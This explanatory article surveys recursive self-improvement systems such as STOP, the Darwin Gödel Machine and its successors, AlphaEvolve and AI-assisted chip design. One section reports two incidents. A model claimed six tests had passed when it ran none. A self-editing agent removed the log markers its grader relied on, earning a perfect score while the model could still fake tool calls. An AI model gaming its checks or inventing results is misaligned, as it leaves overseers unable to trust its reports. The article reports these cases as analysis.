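GPT-3.5's ideas were often reasonable, but the code it wrote for them was too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers replaced bits of text at random, with a small chance of damaging each line. If that chance is 2 per cent, a ten-line parity program stays intact 82 per cent of the time, but a 60-line improver only 30 per cent of the time. The meta-utility misses most of this danger because it tests improvers on short programs, and the damage appears when an improver edits its own longer code. In other runs, nearly every candidate did harm, so the best score went to an improver that returned its input unchanged by mistake, which made further progress impossible.

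The loop therefore amplifies whatever the model tends to do. Each round starts with the improver that the last one produced, so the small gains or errors of a typical round build up. More rounds don't make up for a model that is too weak. A good first score doesn't show that a model is strong enough either, since GPT-3.5 had the higher first score but lacked the ability to write a longer and more abstract program correctly. With three models and essentially one task, the experiment shows that some models are strong enough and others aren't, but it can't locate the threshold.

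Zelikman and colleagues doubted that any open model of the time would work consistently in their loop. Open models have since improved a great deal. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, report that a fairly small one, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 50.8 to 93.3 per cent on a coding benchmark through changes to its scaffold alone. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains in all nine combinations of model and benchmark tested. Unlike the seed improver, its method accepts an edit only if performance holds up both on the problems used to develop the edit and on others kept aside. Models have improved and selection has become stricter at the same time, so it's hard to tell how much each contributes to the gains.

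Writing a good scaffold and working well inside one may be different skills, and *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a study from this year that separates them. STOP uses one model for both, so a falling score could reflect weakness at either, although the faulty code suggests that GPT-3.5's main problem was writing scaffolds.

### Why it is not full recursive self-improvement

STOP's abstract states that the method is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights never change. Good and Schmidhuber imagined machines that could alter every part of themselves, whereas STOP can alter only one program, within a budget and with a scoring function that people chose. Zelikman and colleagues also didn't believe that STOP's scaffolds were better than those experts build by hand.

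Even with fixed weights, scores might level off and then jump again, and the limit may not be known. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that fixed weights plausibly set an ultimate ceiling, but that a new scaffold can let the model produce programs it could not produce with the old one. The paper's mathematical model assumes both the ceiling and this wider range of programs, so the argument shows only that such jumps are possible.

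Another limitation of the meta-utility is that it measures how well an improver handles ordinary programs, not how well it produces other improvers. Measuring the second skill directly seems circular, because it would define a good improver as one that makes good improvers. Zelikman and colleagues avoid this circularity with a score based on coin flips. On heads, the improver is scored on ordinary tasks. On tails, it first rewrites itself, and the coin is flipped again for the new version. If the chance of heads is λ, the process uses an improver 1/λ times on average, so a fair coin gives two uses and a λ of one tenth gives ten. The smaller λ is, the more the score depends on whether an improver's successors can produce good successors of their own, which is close to what Yampolskiy's strict definition of recursive self-improvement requires. This score also takes more computation than the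 meta-utility, which the experiments used.

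## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors: coding agents that edit their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote a program of about 20 lines and kept only its latest version. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied self-rewriting to a complete coding agent. The agent edits its own prompts, tools and control code, and an archive stores every version that still works, including those that score worse than the version they came from. The language model inside the agent stays frozen.

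The Darwin Gödel Machine, or DGM, also has no separate score for improvers. STOP needed one because improving a parity program and improving an improver are different tasks. The DGM's agent fixes code, and editing itself is the same kind of task. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that scores higher on coding problems will be better at improving itself, and the whole design depends on this assumption.

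### One round of the loop

The first agent is deliberately simple. It consists of a frozen model with two tools, one that runs shell commands and one that views, creates or overwrites whole files. A run has 80 rounds, each of which produces one new agent:

1. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a bug report.
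3. The parent carries out the proposal on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks. If it does well enough it attempts 50 more, and in the more expensive of the two experiments the strongest children attempt a further 140.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score. Otherwise the system discards it.

According to the paper's appendix, o1 analyses the parent agent's failures, using a prompt that the agent can't edit. The main text describes the parent as doing this analysis itself. The agent also can't change the selection rule or the tests.

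If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, the selection rule gives it the weight

*w* = 1/(1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

and its chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that have had few children. Suppose the archive holds three agents. The best solves 50 per cent of its tasks and has nine children, another solves 40 per cent and has none, and the weakest solves 20 per cent and has none. Their chances are 14, 73 and 13 per cent. The weakest agent is almost as likely to be the next parent as the best one, since nine attempts to build on the best have already used up some of its promise.

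### Six edits to one agent

The more expensive experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Zhang and colleagues print every change that separates the first agent from the best one found there:

1. The agent rejects its own solution if it is empty or changes only test files, and tries again, up to three times in all.
2. The viewing tool can show a range of lines instead of the whole file.
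3. The editing tool can replace a single passage instead of overwriting the whole file.
4. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and continues.
5. The agent writes up to three solutions, runs the project's existing tests on each and picks the best.
6. Each new attempt starts from a record of the earlier ones and their test results.

The third edit produced agent 24, from which many later agents descend. With the old tool, the model had to reproduce an entire file to change one line, and a mistake anywhere could break code unrelated to the bug. The new command replaces an old passage with a new one only if the old passage occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise it returns an error, which prevents the model from changing the wrong part of the file. The parent agent also wrote tests for the new command, including one that tries to replace a line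 that occurs three times and confirms that the file is unchanged.

These edits would not surprise an engineer who builds coding agents, and the first one has a flaw. Its check recognises test files by how their path begins or ends, so it would miss one in a subfolder, such as `package/tests/test_table.py`. Yampolskiy worried about small, untested errors of this sort, although this one did no visible harm.

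In the lineage from the first agent to the best, the agents created in rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both, so none of their descendants, including the best agent, would have been created.

### Scores, costs and a flawed benchmark

The best agent solved 50.0 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first. The other experiment used Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, and the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent (from 32 exercises to 69). On the 50 exercises that guided the search, it rose more, from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent. Such a gap is normal when a search picks the best of dozens of candidates on a small test, because the winner's score partly reflects luck or a good fit to those exercises.

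To find out which parts of the design mattered, Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions for the same number of rounds.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always branches from the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Dropping the archive removed nearly all of the gain. When the system keeps only the latest agent, one bad edit harms every later round. Always building on the best agent works better, but still scores about ten points below the full system on either benchmark. The third row tests self-improvement itself by letting the agents change while the editor stays the same. That version improved early and then levelled off.

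The versions were compared over the same number of rounds, but a full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each. Much of the money went on testing, at roughly $350 for one agent on 60 tasks. The full DGM produced more agents that were worth testing, and better agents tended to make more calls to the model, so it's hard to separate the benefit of self-improvement from that of spending more. Three repeats of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there wasn't a fluke. Zhang and colleagues report no such repeats on SWE-bench.

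The DGM's SWE-bench score has since become less informative. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had checked. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 (about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the subset) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark as flawed. These faults affect the first and the best agent alike, since both ran on the same model, so they probably don't explain the 30-point rise, unless a better scaffold also makes it easier to reproduce a fix the model remembers from training. But they make the best agent's score of 50 per cent a poor guide to how many bugs it would fix in an unfamiliar project.

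### An agent that defeated the check

Besides coding, Zhang and colleagues gave the DGM the goal of stopping the model they were using, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from making up command output. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its output as plain text without running anything. In one case, it said six tests had passed when it had run none.

The grader relied on markers that the agent's code wrote into the log whenever a tool ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for a log without imitations and a second for using real tools throughout. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent and told it not to change the markers.

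Over 150 rounds, agent 96 reached a score of 1.67. Its lineage had tried legitimate fixes, such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Agent 114 reached a perfect 2.0 after only two edits, but the second edit removed the log markers that the grader used to detect invented tool calls. The model could still invent tool calls, and the grader could no longer detect them.

A comment in the edited code describes the change as a move to a "structured format", which reads like ordinary tidying. Nothing suggests a plan to deceive, and the loop can produce such an edit without one. If edits are kept according to their score, one that disables the grader can be kept just like one that solves the problem, and disabling the grader is often easier.

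Such cases were less frequent when the agent couldn't read the checking code, but hiding it wasn't enough here because the evidence still came from code the agent could rewrite. A sound grader therefore has to gather its own evidence, as SWE-bench does by running hidden tests on the finished solution. Even then, the agent may improve only on the kind of task the grader tests.

Archive search makes gaming the grader more dangerous but easier to undo. An agent that partly games its grader gets a high score and so has more children, which inherit the exploit. But the archive also keeps versions without the exploit, so people can return to them once they notice the problem. In this case they noticed it by reading the code, whereas ranking by score alone would have put agent 114 first.

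### Judging a parent by its descendants

The DGM selects parents mainly by their own scores, but an agent that is good at fixing bugs can still produce poor children. In 2025, Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, introduced the Huxley-Gödel Machine. It evaluates a potential parent by its clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose two agents have each had two children, and every agent has attempted 50 tasks.

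| | Solved by the parent | Solved by its children | Solved by the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 25 | 15 and 14 | 54 of 150 |
| Agent B | 20 | 26 and 29 | 75 of 150 |

The DGM's rule would favour A by about two to one. The Huxley-Gödel Machine favours B, whose line is getting better. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the machine draws a random number for each agent from a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that is centred near the clade's success rate and narrows as the number of tests grows. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. An agent whose clade has had few tests has a wide curve, so it is sometimes chosen despite the clade's mediocre record.

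The method also tests agents one task at a time instead of in fixed batches. It creates a new agent only when the total number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of existing agents. With a power of one half and ten agents, for example, it needs at least 100 tests before it creates another. The method thus runs more of its tests on promising agents and few on unpromising ones.

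According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, Wang and colleagues prove that knowing the true value of this clade measure is enough, under certain assumptions, to simulate Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. The theorem justifies looking at descendants, but the true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so the method has to estimate it from the few that do.

### Learning from more than one failure

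The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, keeps this way of choosing parents but changes the information the editor receives. In the DGM, each edit responds to one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine adds two kinds of comparison. The first gives the editor the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, so that it can look for a weakness they share. The second shows how an agent from a different line handled the same task. If that agent succeeded, the editor tries to identify what it did differently and build the same ability into the failing agent, without copying the successful agent's code.

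They explain the benefit with a simple model. In it, an agent is a row of *L* switches, *d* of which are wrong, and each task needs *k* particular switches to be right. The chance of solving a random task is about ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*. With 20 switches, four of them wrong, and tasks that need three, the chance is 0.8³, or 51 per cent.

After a failed task, the editor has three switches that could be at fault. If only one is wrong, a random choice is right a third of the time. If a second failure has the same cause and shares only that switch with the first, the editor can identify it with certainty. But two failures may have different causes, in which case the switch they share may be fine. Liu and colleagues' proof that comparisons help assumes the evidence is sound, which excludes this case.

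Liu and colleagues' small Qwen model reached 93.3 per cent on the Polyglot benchmark, and the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 96.9 per cent in the same scaffold. They also point out that Qwen overtook GPT-5, which is about 117 times its size according to an outside estimate they cite. This compares a scaffold that evolved on Polyglot with a score from a public leaderboard, so it is better evidence about the scaffold than about the two models.

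### Improvement without test scores

All of these systems do a lot of testing. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (November 2026) asked whether the loop needs coding tests at all. In their method, ELITE, the model studies the agent's code and proposes several different improvements. It builds each one on its own copy of the same parent, then reads the results to see which complement, duplicate or contradict one another. It then writes one child that combines the compatible changes.

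No agent attempts a benchmark task during this process. Automatic checks establish only that each program compiles, has the required parts and stays within the permitted changes. The combined child must also pass a short trial of its tool calls and main steps. If it fails, the parent stays in place.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, the first agent scored 60.0 per cent. ELITE raised this to 85.6 per cent, the DGM to 86.7 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 88.3. The three methods finished less than two tasks apart, so their order means little. But ELITE was 8.8 times as fast as the DGM and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which implies that judging parents by their clade cut the DGM's time by nearly two-thirds. These ratios could change under settings other than those Ren and colleagues used.

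If hundreds of test runs add so little, the model must already be fairly good at predicting which changes improve a coding agent. It may infer them from the code, or it may have learned them in training, since people have published many designs for such agents. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, the loop would mostly apply what the model learned in training, and would stop finding improvements once it had used all of that.

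ELITE has no score to game, which removes the problem of agent 114, but it also can't detect when a well-written change makes the agent worse. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks that the programs were valid, so some grading was still necessary.

### How much depends on the frozen model

The DGM experiments can separate the scaffold's effect from the model's, because Zhang and colleagues took the first and the best agent from each run and swapped in other models.

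| Benchmark | Model in the agent | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the scaffold made a large difference to every model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no higher than its predecessor in the first agent but nearly ten points higher in the best one, so the first agent's crude tools had limited the newer model.

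On Polyglot, by contrast, putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the unimproved agent raised the score from 14.2 to 32.0 per cent, a slightly larger gain than 80 rounds of self-modification produced with o3-mini. With either Claude model, the improved scaffold then added just over one percentage point, about three exercises out of 225. This suggests that most of the edits made up for weaknesses specific to o3-mini, though Zhang and colleagues cite these results too as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models.

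Transfer between the two benchmarks was also uneven. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself, which scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench. One possible reason is that a Polyglot exercise usually involves a single file, so an agent has little need to develop tools for navigating a large project.

There are signs that improvements to scaffolds have a limit. OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, scored 51.0 per cent on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same Claude model, one point more than the best DGM agent. The two were developed independently, and both may have reached about the limit of what scaffolds of that period could get out of that model. The three methods that Ren and colleagues compared also ended with similar scores. But the Qwen result shows that the limit can be a long way off, and once scores pass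 90 per cent, the benchmark itself leaves little room for improvement.

Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the DGM. They suggest that later versions could rewrite their own training code and so change the model's weights, but they left this out because of the cost.

### Whether better coders are better self-improvers

The main evidence for the DGM's central assumption is the comparison with a fixed editor. When the agents edited themselves, 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code, compared with 26 when the first agent made every edit. The final scores were also about ten points higher with self-editing on both benchmarks.

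The Polyglot half of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks while Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent's code. The editor was therefore Claude running in the new scaffold, and the table above shows that this combination had hardly improved at Polyglot. Most of the ten-point lead must have another explanation. The better tools may have helped Claude edit the agent's code in ways that Polyglot doesn't measure, or the additional testing may have helped. Either way, the benchmark score was a poor measure of how good the editor had become.

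Outside coding, the assumption has no obvious basis. There is no reason to expect an agent that gets better at judging research papers to get better at editing programs. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the improvement procedure itself editable. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent replaces the fixed o1 prompt. In the main experiments, the archive and the selection rule are unchanged.

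The hyperagents roughly matched the DGM in coding, rising from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full Polyglot set. The difference was larger on two other tasks. In one, an agent reads a research paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot during training. The agents practised on writing formulas that make the robot walk, then were tested on writing one that makes it raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

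| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The zeros for paper decisions are misleading. The first agent failed because its answers were in the wrong format, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from fixing the format. Judging by notes that one hyperagent stored, conferences had accepted about half of the papers, so random guessing would have scored about 0.5. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM is not statistically significant, but they reached their score without hand adaptation.

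Zhang and colleagues then ran a test very close to the one for recursion, comparing the original improver with improved ones on a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Each meta agent had 50 rounds to improve the initial task agent and could not change itself. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of 0.0, while meta agents from the earlier hyperagent runs, which had never worked on mathematics, achieved 0.62. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM runs had improved at the same two earlier tasks as the hyperagents, but they produced no gain when asked to improve other agents in a similar test.

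In this respect the hyperagents had become better improvers. Their code suggests that this came from two additions, a record of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions. In one entry, a hyperagent noted that an earlier version was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, that a later version was better balanced, and that the next change had gone too far. The size of the gain should be treated with some caution, since the starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format. An editor that remembers what it has tried may simply be much more likely to fix the format and keep the fix.

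The advantage also shrank in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues let the hyperagents edit themselves for 200 rounds on the same grading task, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The experienced ones had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds with a fixed meta agent, so 150 more rounds and the freedom to keep improving the meta agent added only 0.010. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. Both groups scored slightly below a human-designed grader, which reached 0.670 on the same test, so the limit may lie in the frozen model or the task rather than in the meta agent.

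## AlphaEvolve: AI-written algorithms that make AI training cheaper

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own tools but did not change their underlying model. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, mostly improves programs that people give it rather than its own code. It runs on Gemini, a family of language models, and it made Gemini's training slightly cheaper by improving a program in the training software.

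### A population of programs

Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary search that branches from an archive of scored programs. Programmers have used this idea for decades, but they had to write the rules for altering a program by hand, and good rules are hard to design. In AlphaEvolve, a language model makes the alterations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a cycle that runs like this:

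1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few other good ones as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, together with their scores and the user's description of the problem.
3. The model replies with edits. Each edit gives a passage to find and the text that should replace it.
4. The system applies the edits to produce a child, and the grader scores it.
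5. The child goes into the database with its scores and may become a parent later.

The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always branched from its best agent. AlphaEvolve keeps its own population of programs varied by borrowing from two older methods. The first keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if one kind scores lower. The second splits the population into "islands" that develop separately.

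The 2025 version used two models, a fast one (Gemini 2.0 Flash) for most of the edits and a stronger one (Gemini 2.0 Pro) for occasional better ideas. FunSearch, its predecessor at DeepMind, could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a small model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of replies. Because it has so few candidates, it can spend around 100 hours of computing testing each one.

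Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with parts of it switched off. Results got significantly worse when every edit started from the original program, and when only a small model wrote the edits. The second result matters for self-improvement because it means a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve can also improve its own prompts, because the model suggests instructions for them that evolve in a separate database.

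The method doesn't depend on Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### What the user has to supply

A user provides a description of the problem, a starting program and a grader. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude, with functions that just return a constant. Comments in the code mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and the rest stays fixed.

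Suppose a mathematician wants the largest possible network with a certain property. The grader runs the program, checks that the resulting network has the property, and returns its size. When testing takes a lot of computation, the user can order the tests from easiest to hardest so that weak programs fail early. Novikov and colleagues found that grading programs on several scores often works better than using one, even if the user cares about only one of them, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

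The search needs an automated grader, because a person could not judge thousands of candidates. A grader with gaps is not enough, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114 showed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months finding the unstated constraints that would steer the system towards valid answers.

This rules out a lot of work. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that need manual experiments. A language model can add a score for qualities such as simplicity, but they have not optimised the system for such judgements. InfoQ (2026) quotes a programmer who doubts that the method will work for ordinary business software, where nobody has defined success precisely.

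A proof can sometimes replace the test. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had found quantum circuits that need fewer computing resources, though today's quantum computers are still too small to run them. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), each idea had to pass Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, before the teams could share it. The company says the agents cut the resources needed for one circuit, for research on nuclear fusion, by a factor of 11.8. Schmidhuber wanted proofs this strong for a machine's changes to itself, but these proofs cover only the circuits.

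### Multiplying matrices in 48 steps

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly. Multiplying two 2 by 2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven, though it needs more additions. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 grid of smaller 2 by 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

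For 56 years, nobody found a method that needed fewer than 49 multiplications with ordinary numbers and could be nested in this way to multiply larger matrices. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part.

AlphaEvolve found these matrix multiplication methods by improving a program that searches for them. The starting program was a standard optimiser that adjusts numbers until they describe a correct multiplication method. The grader ran each new version from several random starting points and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it got there. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values, so that the method had to be exact. AlphaEvolve's changes, made over 15 edits, included adding random noise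 to help the search explore and penalising values far from whole or half numbers. The approach improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix, but for 3 by 3 matrices it only matched the best known count of 23 multiplications.

Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves 2 per cent, and the saving compounds when the method is nested. Two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices allow five levels of 4 by 4 blocks, and (48/49)⁵ is about 0.90, so the new method needs 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But additions and moving numbers in and out of memory also take time. Dumas and Pernet (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, soon removed the need for complex numbers. In September 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduced the method to 48 multiplications and 204 other operations,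 but still did not claim a measured gain in speed. The record is good evidence that the search can find things experts missed, though Google's savings came from more routine code.

### Savings in Google's data centres

| Task | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines | The rule then in use | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix multiplication in Gemini's training | A rule written by experts | 23% faster on average, and training time down 1% |
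| The attention step in a model running on GPUs | Code already optimised by a compiler | 32% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip | A highly optimised design | Removes unnecessary bits |

The first result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while most of its processors are still idle, and nobody can then use those processors. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for ranking the machines that have room for a job. If *c* is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory, the machine's score is

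−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 8 GB free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 5 GB free, so *c* is 0.1, *m* is 0.8 and the score is about −9. The job goes to A. On B, it would have left 18 processors free but only 1 GB of memory for them to use.

AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator that replays past workloads. Google's engineers then tested it on recent workloads that had not been used to develop it. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the gain of 0.7 per cent, which is like having 7,000 more machines for every million. The rule can't do much damage, since it only ranks machines that Borg has already identified as suitable.

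In the second result, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve itself runs on. A kernel is a small, heavily tuned program that runs on an AI chip, and this one multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tile size, and candidate rules were scored by how long the kernel took to run on real chips. Half of the matrix shapes were used to guide the search, and the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes.

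A kernel that runs 23 per cent faster takes about 19 per cent less time. If that cut total training time by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the original total, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

AlphaEvolve reduced tuning work much more than it reduced training time. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning went from several months of engineering to days, whereas Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. Engineers can spend the time saved on other work, a benefit not included in the 1 per cent reduction in training time.

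The circuit change was the weakest of these results. Google's designers confirmed that it was correct and put it into an upcoming chip, but other software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

### What Google has reported since

A year later, Google DeepMind's progress report *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's AI chips. In the report, Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, says AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. The report gives no measurement for that circuit, but it says AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a chip's fast memory should keep, which had previously taken people months. It also says AlphaEvolve cut the excess data written by Spanner, Google's database, by 20 per cent.

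Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*). One early user, the payments company Klarna, had doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. This gain was much larger than Gemini's 1 per cent, probably because specialists had spent far less time on Klarna's training code, which left more to improve.

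The May 2026 report gives no new figure for Gemini's own training, and Google Cloud still advertises the 1 per cent saving from 2025. Google may have made further savings without publishing them, but nobody outside the company can check whether a second round saved as much as the first.

### Ten rounds of one per cent

Suppose that it did, and that every later round also cuts training time by 1 per cent. After ten rounds, training would take 9.6 per cent less time (0.99¹⁰ = 0.904), so Google could do 10.6 per cent more training with the same chips and number of days. Halving the training time would take 69 rounds.

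Novikov and colleagues describe the gains so far as "moderate" and say that each round of the loop takes months. At three months a round, ten rounds would take two and a half years, and 69 would take about 17.

The loop could also speed itself up, since a model that trains faster is ready sooner for the next round. On the generous assumption that each whole round, including the parts unrelated to training, takes 1 per cent less time than the one before, ten rounds take 28.7 months instead of 30.

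Even this assumes that the gains never run out, but gains from faster kernels eventually will. If AlphaEvolve made every part of Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, training time would fall by 19 per cent, but it could not keep repeating that speedup on the same chip, which can do only a limited number of calculations a second.

More importantly, cheaper training produces the same model for less money. An explosion would need each round to produce a noticeably better improver, and a tenth more training is unlikely to do that. Novikov and colleagues propose a more direct route, training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve achieves so that the model can produce similar results without the long search. They expect this would probably improve the next AlphaEvolve too. In 2025, this was a plan with no reported results.

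### Rewriting circuits at OpenAI

A faster chip raises the limit on how fast software can run. Chip design also suits this kind of search because engineers write circuits as code, in languages such as Verilog, and existing tools can estimate a circuit's quality before anyone builds it. The usual measures are performance, power and area (PPA).

In a post of 18 November 2026, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI reported that its models had rewritten circuits for the chipmaker AMD. By the company's own figures, they improved PPA (power, performance and area) by up to 14 per cent on parts of AMD's flagship GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work. Engineers had already heavily optimised the baseline design. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes into a design that it sent for manufacturing. It also verified gains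 of less than 10 per cent in key parts of its next flagship CPU.

"Up to 14 per cent" describes the best result, not the improvement in the whole chip, and OpenAI doesn't explain how it combines three measures into one percentage. It also doesn't define a year of progress. Taken at face value, the claim means this step of the design went at least 2.4 times as fast as usual. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* also points out that OpenAI doesn't disclose which models did the work.

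OpenAI gives more detail about Jalapeño, its first chip, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. The design team estimates that changes proposed by OpenAI's models reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13 per cent in one main unit and 10 per cent in another. One redesigned multiplier took up 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. These changes work in the manufactured chip.

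Such savings can come from rewriting circuit code, without a new theory of circuits. In *CktEvo* (2026), an academic benchmark for this kind of rewriting, researchers reviewed a language model's changes by hand and found that it had turned long chains of nested conditions into parallel ones, removed redundant storage, and rewritten code in equivalent forms that the design tools handle better.

The most important check is whether a smaller circuit still does the same job. OpenAI's model used tools from Synopsys, a leading maker of chip-design software, to verify that each rewrite preserved the circuit's behaviour and to measure its effect on power, performance and area (PPA). Engineers had built these tools for human designs, which makes them harder to fool than a grader researchers put together for a single experiment.

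OpenAI's comparison of its models used a looser grader. Each model had to raise the speed of two small open-source processors, measured in instructions per second. Counting clock cycles alone would not be enough, because a change can save cycles but still slow the processor down by lowering its clock speed. A core that completes 0.5 instructions per cycle at 400 million cycles a second is faster than one that completes 0.8 at 200 million. A design scored zero if it failed a simulation check or took up more than 16 times the original area. The models did not see the programs used for timing. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors.

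All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one. OpenAI suggests this may be because the models left out features of the originals that the test didn't reward, such as performance counters and some instructions. A limit of 16 times the area is also far higher than any chipmaker would allow.

### The wait for a chip

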